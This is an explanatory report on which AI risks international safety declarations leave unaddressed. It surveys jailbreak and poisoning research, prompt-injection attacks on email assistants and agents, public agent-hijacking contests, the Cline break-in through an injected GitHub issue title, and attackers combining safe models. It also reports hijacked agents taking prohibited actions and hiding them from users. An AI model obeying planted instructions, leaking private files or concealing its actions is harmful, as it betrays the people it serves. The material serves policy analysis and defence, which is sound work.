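# Gaps in international AI safety declarations: which risks high-level commitments leave unaddressed

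## The declarations and what they are said to leave out

International declarations on artificial intelligence (AI) safety are legally non-binding joint statements of governments' shared views and intentions about AI. Governments have issued them at four summits since November 2023, first at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The declarations consist largely of high-level commitments, which are general promises that do not specify how they will be kept. In Seoul, a group of AI companies made commitments of the same kind.

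The UK government (2023) announced the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, and it drew criticism the same day for missing concrete dangers. In SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023), Joseph Thacker, a researcher at the security firm AppOmni, named two risks he could not find in the declaration: adversarial attacks on current models, and adversarial attacks on systems in which the AI can use tools or plugins. An adversarial attack is an input or manipulation designed to make an AI model or system behave against the intent of its developer or user. A plugin connects a chatbot to an outside service, such as a mailbox or a search engine. Thacker worried that the parts of these connected systems could be risky together "even when the model itself isn't capable of anything critically dangerous".

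His sentence makes two independent claims. The claim about models is that people can already attack AI systems that are in everyday use, and that the signatories did not address this. The word "current" matters because the signatories concentrated on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. An attack on a modest customer-service chatbot lies outside that focus, even if it harms customers. The typical attack is the jailbreak, in which a user, without any tools, gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

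The claim about systems is more awkward for policymakers. If danger can come from how someone connects a harmless model to other things, testing the model alone will not find it. Thacker (2023) had set out the reasoning on his own website that May. If an assistant reads material from the open internet and has tools and access to something of value, whoever wrote the material can try to steer the assistant. This attack, called prompt injection, hides instructions in something the AI reads, such as a web page or an email. Thacker advised keeping web search and scraping tools separate from other plugins until developers had a good layer of protection.

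Thacker's employer, AppOmni, is a security vendor with a commercial interest in this subject. In November 2025 it announced a product that blocks prompt injection against AI agents on ServiceNow, a widely used business platform (AppOmni, 2025). People with nothing to sell have raised similar concerns. Fortune (2026) reported that Apostol Vassilev, who works on AI security at NIST, the US government's standards institute, is concerned that no finite set of guardrails holds up against every adversarial prompt. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, likewise warns that attackers can construct inputs that produce results of their own choosing. Both support Thacker's view that the risk exists, but only the texts of the declarations can establish whether they omit it.

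### Four summits and their texts

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. New Zealand joined in October 2024, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration is about 1,300 words long. Its signatories attributed the substantial risks of frontier AI to deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control, and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They set an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing their own risk-based policies, which could differ from country to country. The declaration contains no means of enforcement and no deadline, though the signatories hoped to meet again in 2024.

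The Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May 2024 is harder to follow because it produced several texts with different signatories. On the first day the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, a page or so of principles. They attached a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science, mainly among the AI safety institutes that several governments had begun to set up for research and testing. The next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the longer Seoul Ministerial Statement, as the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records. The ministers' statement is much more detailed than the leaders' and covers chemical and biological weapons, AI that evades human oversight, and thresholds, meaning levels of capability or risk that require stronger safeguards or a halt.

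The Ministerial Statement is the most technical of the governments' texts, but China, one of the leading AI powers, did not sign it. Chinese representatives attended in person and joined the discussions on safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Brazil and Ireland, which had both backed the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the list of signatories, while Mexico and New Zealand are new.

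Sixteen companies signed a separate document in Seoul, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, among others. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, setting out how it assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. Each also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model or system if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies also said they would practise red-teaming, which means testing an AI model or system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. The commitments are voluntary. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI signed in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported, bringing the total to twenty.

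By then the subject of the summits had widened. The British had held an AI Safety Summit, but the French named their meeting in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 the AI Action Summit. It produced the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, which deals mainly with access to AI, market concentration, jobs, energy use and international cooperation. The copy from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a total of 64, probably because others signed later, as the French presidency had said more countries could. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, as Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported while the summit was still under way.

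The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records the member states' approval of the statement as a non-binding instrument ("NBI"). The vote closed on the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened in Paris.

The New Delhi Declaration, adopted at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, drew the most signatories. Published totals differ because three countries joined after its adoption. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives the total at adoption as 88 countries and international organisations, and Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) breaks that down into 86 countries and two organisations. Three days later the total was 91, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations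 join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The copy in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89, including Bangladesh but not the other two.

The United States and the United Kingdom both endorsed the New Delhi text, in which the endorsers mostly "take note of" or "recognize" voluntary platforms, charters and guiding principles. Daily Sabah found no concrete commitments in it. The EU again treated the declaration as a non-binding instrument, the term used in the title of the Council file in the Austrian Parliament's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026). Companies also made voluntary commitments in New Delhi, one of which, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, concerns how well AI works across languages and cultures.

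Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) promises consultations with businesses, researchers and civil society before the summit, which will give critics of the earlier texts a chance to make their case.

### Models, systems and two risks with similar names

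Thacker's claim about systems depends on the distinction between a model and a system, which the summit texts use loosely. A model is the trained network alone, while a system also includes the model's instructions, tools, data sources, permissions and users. Testing a model by itself can reveal a good deal about it, but nothing about the other parts of the system. For example, the same model can be used in a homework helper and in an office assistant that reads and sends a company's mail. The tests on the model may be identical in both cases, but the possible harm is very different.

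The companies in Seoul used the phrase "models or systems" throughout their commitments and did not distinguish between the two when they defined frontier AI. The commitments might therefore cover the whole of an AI office assistant, or in practice only the model inside it.

System-level risk is different from systemic risk. System-level risk comes from how someone combines models, tools, permissions and other AI systems, and cannot be seen in any component alone. Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm to a society or an economy. For example, three heaters and an extension lead may all work properly but start a fire when somebody plugs all three heaters into the lead. That is a system-level risk, and it threatens one house. A blackout that stops a region's trains, hospitals and card payments is a systemic risk, whatever caused it. A risk can be both, if enough people wire their houses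 in the same bad way, but neither kind implies the other. A government's promise to study AI's effects on the whole economy therefore does not by itself cover system-level risk.

"Cybersecurity" is similarly easy to misread. Gary McGraw, cofounder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, pointed out in Fortune that today's benchmarks tend to measure how well AI performs security tasks rather than how secure the AI itself is. The Bletchley signatories mentioned cybersecurity in a passage about what frontier models might be capable of, so they probably meant the use of AI for hacking, whereas Thacker was talking about attacks on AI systems.

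### Three kinds of gap

Critics who say a declaration "leaves out" a risk can mean several things, and they do not always make clear which.

In the simplest kind of gap, the signatories do not mention the risk at all, which is what Thacker alleged. General language makes this harder to check than it looks. The ministers in Seoul declared it imperative to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks". If a phrase like that counted as coverage, no declaration that used one could be said to omit any risk. A fair test must count a risk as mentioned only if a reader could recognise that particular risk from the wording.

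Some commitments name a risk but do not require anyone in particular to act on it by any date. This is a different failing from omitting the risk. The Seoul Ministerial Statement lists both of Thacker's subjects, attacks and the "broader system" around a model, among the things that criteria for assessing risk "may include". His November 2023 objection therefore does not apply unchanged to the Statement. Critics can reasonably argue instead that a place on an optional list is too little.

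Another kind of gap is the unkept promise, where the text contains a measure that the signatories fail to carry out. The ministers in Seoul aimed to develop proposals on thresholds before the Paris summit, and the companies promised safety frameworks by the same date. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025, out of the twenty that had signed by then. Identifying this kind of shortfall requires a record of what the signatories did afterwards, as well as the Seoul documents.

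A promise must be specific enough for others to tell whether it has been broken. Siân John, chief technology officer at the security consultancy NCC Group, welcomed the Bletchley Declaration but asked for "clear and measurable targets" to judge progress against. The signatories had resolved "to sustain an inclusive global dialogue", and it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that a government had failed to do so. A vague text is in this respect safer for its signatories than a precise one, so counting broken promises will make those who promised least look better than they should.

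Thacker also objected to the Bletchley Declaration's reach, a complaint that fits none of these categories. In ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*, he argued that open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use, were close behind the big companies and would not follow the guidelines. Even if governments named every risk, attached a measure to each and kept their word, a developer who had never agreed to any of it could still release a model.

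## How adversarial attacks work on a model

Thacker's complaint about current models assumes that a model can pass its developer's tests and still fail when attacked. This happens because testers and attackers use different inputs. Developers train a model on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its own answers, until it helps with ordinary requests and refuses dangerous ones. This safety training works best on requests that resemble the training examples, so a tester who asks typical questions will see few harmful answers. An attacker looks for unusual questions that the training did not cover.

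Let q(x) be the share of ordinary use that consists of input x, and f(x) the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to it. An ordinary test estimates the average failure rate, which is the sum of q(x)f(x) over all inputs. Safety training lowers that sum mainly by lowering f(x) for the inputs people often send. If almost nobody sends an input, its f(x) can be close to 1 without noticeably raising the average. An attacker looks for an input with a high f(x), however small q(x) is.

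The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, cites research in which chatbots were more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are rare in their training data. Attackers can look for this weakness, and speakers of those languages may run into it by accident.

Developers respond with adversarial training, in which they construct attacks themselves and train the model to withstand them. But this requires specific examples of failure, so developers are always catching up with new attacks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a single crowdsourcing project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

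Developers also cannot prove that their defences are complete. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), contrasts this with cryptography, where mathematicians can prove some methods secure under stated conditions. Nobody has such proofs for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and researchers have begun to prove limits on what common defences can achieve. Developers therefore adopt most defences because they seem to work, and a new kind of attack may defeat them.

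### The main classes of attack

The NIST taxonomy separates predictive AI, which assigns labels or makes forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text, images or code. It classifies attacks by when they happen and what the attacker wants, can do and knows. An attacker may want to stop a service from working, make it give wrong results or extract private information. Attackers of generative AI may also want to get round the safeguards against misuse. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, a black-box attacker can do little more than send it inputs and read the outputs, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between.

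An evasion attack alters an input so that a model misclassifies it. An image classifier turns a picture into a score for each possible label. A white-box attacker can calculate how each pixel affects those scores, then change many pixels very slightly in the direction that favours the wrong label. The picture may look unchanged to a person. A black-box attacker has to find the right changes by trial and error. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that classifiers mistook for speed limit signs, and altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes. A focus on frontier AI largely leaves out predictive AI, which they note still accounts for most industrial use.

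Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker inserts or changes some training data, or tampers with a ready-made model that others will build on. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a particular pattern to some training examples. The finished model behaves normally until that pattern appears in an input, then gives the result the attacker chose. Ordinary tests are very unlikely to contain the pattern. Poisoning is an old problem that researchers described for spam filters in 2008, but large models learn from internet text that anyone can write. In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, reported work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggesting that data poisoning may be easier than experts had believed.

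Other attackers want information. By questioning a model, they may be able to tell whether a particular person's record was in its training data, or to reconstruct some of that data, which is serious if the developer trained the model on medical records. Model extraction targets the model's design or its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Someone who has all the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. An attacker could also get the weights by breaking into a server, but Vassilev and colleagues leave that to traditional cybersecurity. A promise to prevent the theft of models would need to cover both model extraction and server break-ins.

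Jailbreaks are the misuse attacks that frontier companies worry about most, and they require only an ordinary user's access. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), a study by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, breaks jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. These blocks include fictional framings, false claims of authority and ways of disguising text. There are more than a hundred million valid combinations, too many to test one by one. Prompt injection can use similar wording tricks, but the attacker is a third party rather than the user.

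### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once, so even a safeguard that stops 99.9% of attacks can eventually fail. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%.

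| Chance of success per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

When a developer makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This helps a good deal if attempts are expensive or risk exposure, but much less if a script can send thousands overnight. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If a defence lets through 5% of single attempts, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

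Real attempts are not independent, however, so the 63% estimate can be too high or too low. Similar attempts tend to fail together. If someone sends a thousand rewordings of a trick the developer has already trained the model against, the last is hardly more likely to work than the first, and 63% is much too high. Timm and colleagues had to correct for such redundant candidates when they estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak.

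The attacker's strategy also depends on how the 0.1% average success rate is spread across prompts. If every prompt works once in a thousand tries, the attacker can simply repeat the same one. If one prompt in a thousand always works and the rest never do, repetition is useless and the attacker has to keep changing the prompt.

An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts, because p rises as the attempts go on. After a success, the attacker can also reuse the jailbreak or publish it, and the next person may need only one attempt. The developer can limit n by banning suspicious accounts, or lower p by blocking a technique, but only if it runs the model on its own servers. The formula therefore shows why a small chance of success per attempt is not reassuring, but it does not predict any particular attack well.

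### How well safeguards hold

Many published defences look stronger than they are because they were not properly tested against attackers who learn. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 of them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks got through, but they had used fixed collections of known attacks, or automated searches that were weak or not designed for the defence in question.

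Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, choosing an attack to suit each one and letting it adapt. In the automated versions, a program repeatedly proposed prompts, scored the results and revised the most promising ones. More than 500 people also tried to break defences by hand in an online contest. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence repeats the user's instructions after any untrusted text to keep the model following them. Fixed attacks had beaten it as rarely as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search beat it more than 95% of the time. Against another defence, which relied on training against examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant filter still failed 71% of the time. On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human contestants, taken together,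 succeeded in all of them.

These results show that the defences can be broken, but not how much effort it takes. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. They also tested each defence alone, whereas companies usually combine several, and some of the 12 were designed to stop prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

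The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a better idea of how much effort attacks take, because the institute timed its attacks on the companies' actual systems. Its red team looked for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across a range of harmful requests. It found one for every system it tested, and the answers it extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

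But jailbreaking had become much slower. The institute tested two leading models, released six months apart, with requests related to biological weapons. An expert jailbroke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. The second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to invent a new technique. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer. It credits extra layers of protection, such as real-time monitoring, and companies' efforts to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly.

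The improvement is uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the institute's red team, put the time at 5 hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. Safeguards against hacking may have improved since then. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

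Davies also found that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. This supports Thacker's worry about developers outside the big companies. Anyone with the weights can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off the filters, and the developer cannot fix copies that have already been downloaded.

Making models more capable will not by itself solve the problem. In data from a public attack contest, the UK AI Security Institute found almost no correlation between models' scores on a standard science test and their resistance to attacks (R² = 0.097, meaning that test scores account for less than 10% of the variation in resistance). The institute concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it.

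The developers' own figures also show improvement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* charts the success rate of prompt injection within ten attempts, which falls across major models released between May 2024 and August 2025 but remains relatively high.

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on the leading models of four companies. They made 1,000 jailbreaks by combining building blocks at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The 360 harmful requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and hacking. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these domains. None was universal against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random jailbreaks and 385 of the expert's were universal, compared with 18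 and 231 against Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

FAR.AI found that the random search for a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that the search would cost more than $14,000 for the two strongest models, if a universal jailbreak of this kind exists at all. A malicious user can choose whichever model is cheapest to break, so excellent safeguards at two companies give the public limited protection.

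Even if none of 1,000 random draws succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Among a hundred million combinations, some 300,000 could therefore work. Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks because of their cost. One of these was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that the UK AI Security Institute introduced in February 2026 for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The evidence most plausibly suggests that cheap attacks no longer break the best-protected models, but that patient and well-funded attackers probably still can.

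### What a commitment would have to specify

In June 2026 a single jailbreak led to the suspension of two of the most capable models for more than two weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of this and on 12 June imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, confirms that the government cited security concerns and later relaxed the controls.

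Anthropic, which has an interest in playing down the jailbreak, considers it minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. If 1% of attempts still got through, a hundred independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success, although Anthropic says that whatever gets through is too vague to help an attacker. The company and the government had no common scale for deciding whether a shutdown was proportionate, and Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to rate a jailbreak's severity. It has proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find.

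Such a scale would help after somebody has found a jailbreak. A government or company that wants to promise robustness in advance has to specify which attacker it has in mind, how much effort that attacker may use, what success rate it will tolerate and when it will test again. A bare promise of "robust" or "secure" models specifies none of these.

Whether a model or defence passes a test can depend on the kind of attacker the test assumes. Timm and colleagues assumed an attacker who recombines known tricks without adapting them to the target, and two models passed. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested held against an attacker who adapts. A commitment should also specify what access the attacker has. For an open-weight model, it makes little sense to assume less than full access to the weights.

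A promise that a model will resist jailbreaks needs a limit on the attacker's effort, measured in hours, queries or money. Without that limit, no company could honestly make the promise, since Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. But if the limit is only ten minutes, a company could keep the promise with safeguards that an expert would break within a few hours.

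A limit on how often attacks may succeed must also specify the number of attempts and the requests that count. Under FAR.AI's 75% rule, a jailbreak that worked on 70% of the requests about explosives, and did no better elsewhere, would not count as universal. Someone also has to judge the answers, and automated graders can miss jailbreaks. When Timm and colleagues checked theirs against human labels, the graders had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, while raising a false alarm on only 2.3% of the harmless answers. The signatories would have to choose an acceptable level of failure themselves, because this is not a technical question. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a level because it depends so heavily on how the model is used.

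Test results go out of date quickly. FAR.AI's expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 but none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer model was as easy to break as the old one, or easier. Anyone relying on the earlier test would have underestimated the new model's resistance to some attacks and overestimated its resistance to others. Companies also change their filters without changing the model, as Anthropic did within three weeks of releasing Fable 5. Even an unchanged model can become less secure when someone publishes a new technique, so a commitment to test only before release would miss attacks invented later.

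## How risk arises from the system around a model

Jailbreak tests measure what a model will tell its user. But if a company connects a model to its files and lets it read email from outside, an attacker who wants those files does not need to be a user.

### An email assistant and a stranger's message

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant that can read messages from strangers, see private files and send messages. Each power is harmless alone, because an assistant that cannot see private files has nothing confidential to reveal, and one that can only see them has no way to send them out. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an assistant that combines all three.

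A data theft can begin when an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email. The software around the model fetches the new messages and combines them with the employee's request and the developer's instructions in one long text. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to find the salary file and send it to an outside address. The model should treat that instruction as material to summarise, but it receives everything as a single sequence of text, and language models cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from. The model may therefore request the salary file, which the software opens because the employee has access to it. The model then requests that the file be sent, and the software sends it because sending messages is also part of the assistant's job. The employee gets a decent summary of the other emails and may not notice the theft.

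Taking away any one of the three powers prevents this theft:

| What the assistant can do | What the stranger's message can achieve |
|---|---|
| Read strangers' messages and see private files | Distort the summary, but send nothing out |
| Read strangers' messages and send messages | Send unwanted messages, but no private files |
| See private files and send messages | Nothing, because the model never reads it |
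| All three | Send private files to the stranger |

Other harms remain possible, as the first two rows show. An assistant can also "send" data to whoever runs a website by loading an image from it.

Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" for attacks like this one. He named it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also depends on mixing trusted and untrusted text. Willison thinks developers who confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking often ignore the problem, because they do not much care if a chatbot embarrasses the company that made it.

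A tester who has access only to the model can discover only part of the risk. If the tester pastes in an email with a hidden instruction, the model may well follow it, but without access to files or a mailbox it can only produce text. The tester learns that the model can be manipulated this way, but not how much harm could result, because that depends on the permissions somebody later gives it.

Even a model's susceptibility to prompt injection depends on the system around it. In February 2026, Anthropic published figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat compared. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts at prompt injection failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.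 The reasoning mode may explain some of the difference, but a buyer who saw only the coding result would have badly underestimated the risk of using the model to operate a computer.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, is a close counterpart to the email assistant. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses a flaw in Copilot that let an outsider obtain internal data by sending one email, without the recipient clicking on anything. The firm Aim Security found the flaw and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed it in May 2025 and saw no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

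According to Willison, vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the route through which the data leaves. They can do this only for products they assemble themselves. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, encourages users to combine tools from different sources, so the dangerous combination may exist only on one person's computer. In that case, no model developer will have tested it, even if the developer keeps all its commitments. Willison advises these users to avoid the combination. In 2023, Thacker similarly advised keeping web tools separate from other plugins.

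### Public contests to hijack agents

An AI agent is a system in which a model uses tools to carry out a multi-step task. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou and colleagues (2025) measured how well agents resist attack by inviting the public to attack them. The contest ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on a platform owned by the security company Gray Swan AI, and the UK AI Security Institute and several leading AI companies sponsored it. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes.

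Participants attacked agents built on 22 frontier models in 44 simulated deployments. Each agent had simulated tools and rules to follow, such as not disclosing one patient's medical records to another. The organisers hid the names of the models. AI judges scored the attacks, and human experts settled appeals. Of about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

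Participants could address the agent directly, as in a chat, or plant instructions in material it would read. The planted instructions worked far more often:

| Forbidden behaviour | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All behaviours | 5.7% | 27.1% |

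These percentages are shares of user sessions, not single attempts, and the overall figure for direct attacks includes a fourth category, in which the agent adopted a forbidden objective. Participants chose their own methods, so the comparison was not controlled. Still, the choice of method alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The gap is widest for actions, which a chatbot without tools cannot take.

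Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. One query produced 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and ten queries produced nearly all of them in most models. Because the attacks had all worked at least once before, these figures describe an attacker who already has a good collection of them rather than a beginner.

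The next contest, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), was harder for attackers. They had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. This matters because users tend to read the reply and not the long log of what the agent did. In one scenario, a marketing email got an assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Removing the assistant's ability to send messages would not have helped, because no data left the company.

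This time 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. The participants had an advantage over real attackers because they could see the preceding conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

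That bound applies to the people who took part. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained by having it compete against models learning to resist it. In a copy of the second contest, GPT-Red succeeded against the model GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human contestants. OpenAI also tested it on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

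### The break-in at Cline

Criminals and pranksters have begun to use these methods too. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security firm Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The case of Cline, a company that makes an AI coding assistant, is better documented.

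On 21 December 2025, Cline set up an automated process in which Anthropic's Claude sorted bug reports submitted on GitHub, a website for sharing code. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, and Claude could run commands on the machine that processed it. The process had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared temporary storage with another process that published new versions of the software every night and held the passwords for doing so. A stranger could therefore use a bug report to steer Claude and get those passwords, although neither process was supposed to allow this.

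The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until he made it public on 9 February, then removed the process within 30 minutes. While replacing its passwords, the company deleted the wrong one and left an exposed one active. On 17 February somebody used it to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed a separate AI agent called OpenClaw on users' computers without their consent. The altered version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads.

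Cline explains how an attacker could have obtained the password, but does not explicitly say that this attacker got it that way. An outside investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), traces the break-in to a particular bug report whose title contained a prompt injection. The damage was slight, since OpenClaw is legitimate software and Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data.

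Ordinary carelessness contributed a good deal, and a prompt reply to Khan would probably have prevented the break-in. But the original mistake was to let an AI that read strangers' text run commands, which Cline now calls "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Cline's remedies were all changes to the system around the model. It removed the AI sorting process, ruled out command access for any successor and stopped using long-lived passwords to publish its software.

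### Dividing a task among several models

Attackers can also combine models themselves, as *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed in an early demonstration. Many harmful tasks have a difficult part that is harmless on its own and an easy part that is harmful. The attacker gives the difficult part to a frontier model and the easy part to a weaker model that does not refuse it. The attacker does not need to jailbreak the frontier model, which never produces anything harmful.

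Jones and colleagues formally define the threat as an attacker who can use a set of models. At each turn, the attacker looks at all the outputs so far, then chooses a model and a prompt. The attacker wins if any output meets a specified condition for harm within a fixed number of turns. A test of one model covers only the case in which the attacker can use no other model.

In one experiment, researchers asked models to write working programs that contained a deliberate security flaw. The 300 tasks paired each of 100 programming problems with three possible flaws. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, succeeded in none because it refused. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, usually complied but wrote poor code, and succeeded in about 3% at best. When Claude wrote a sound program and Llama then added the flaw, the success rate was 43%. Giving both steps to one model did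 not help, so the gain came from combining the models.

In the title, "safe" describes both Claude, which refused, and Llama, which was not capable enough. Mistral 7B, another weak model, already succeeded in 24% of the tasks alone, and in 50% with Claude's help. GPT-4 judged whether the code worked and contained the flaw, and an AI wrote the problems. Grading errors probably can't explain a jump from 3% to 43%, but the exact figures are less certain.

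When a task was hard for a person to divide, Jones and colleagues had the weak model divide it. The weak model proposed harmless problems related to the harmful one, the frontier model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples. This also worked for hacking scripts and manipulative tweets. Success generally rose with the quality of both models, so the researchers expected the problem to grow. A developer's test results can therefore become outdated when another company releases a model. More recent experiments study agents that read and reuse one another's work, rather than an attacker directing several models.

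### Agents that influence one another

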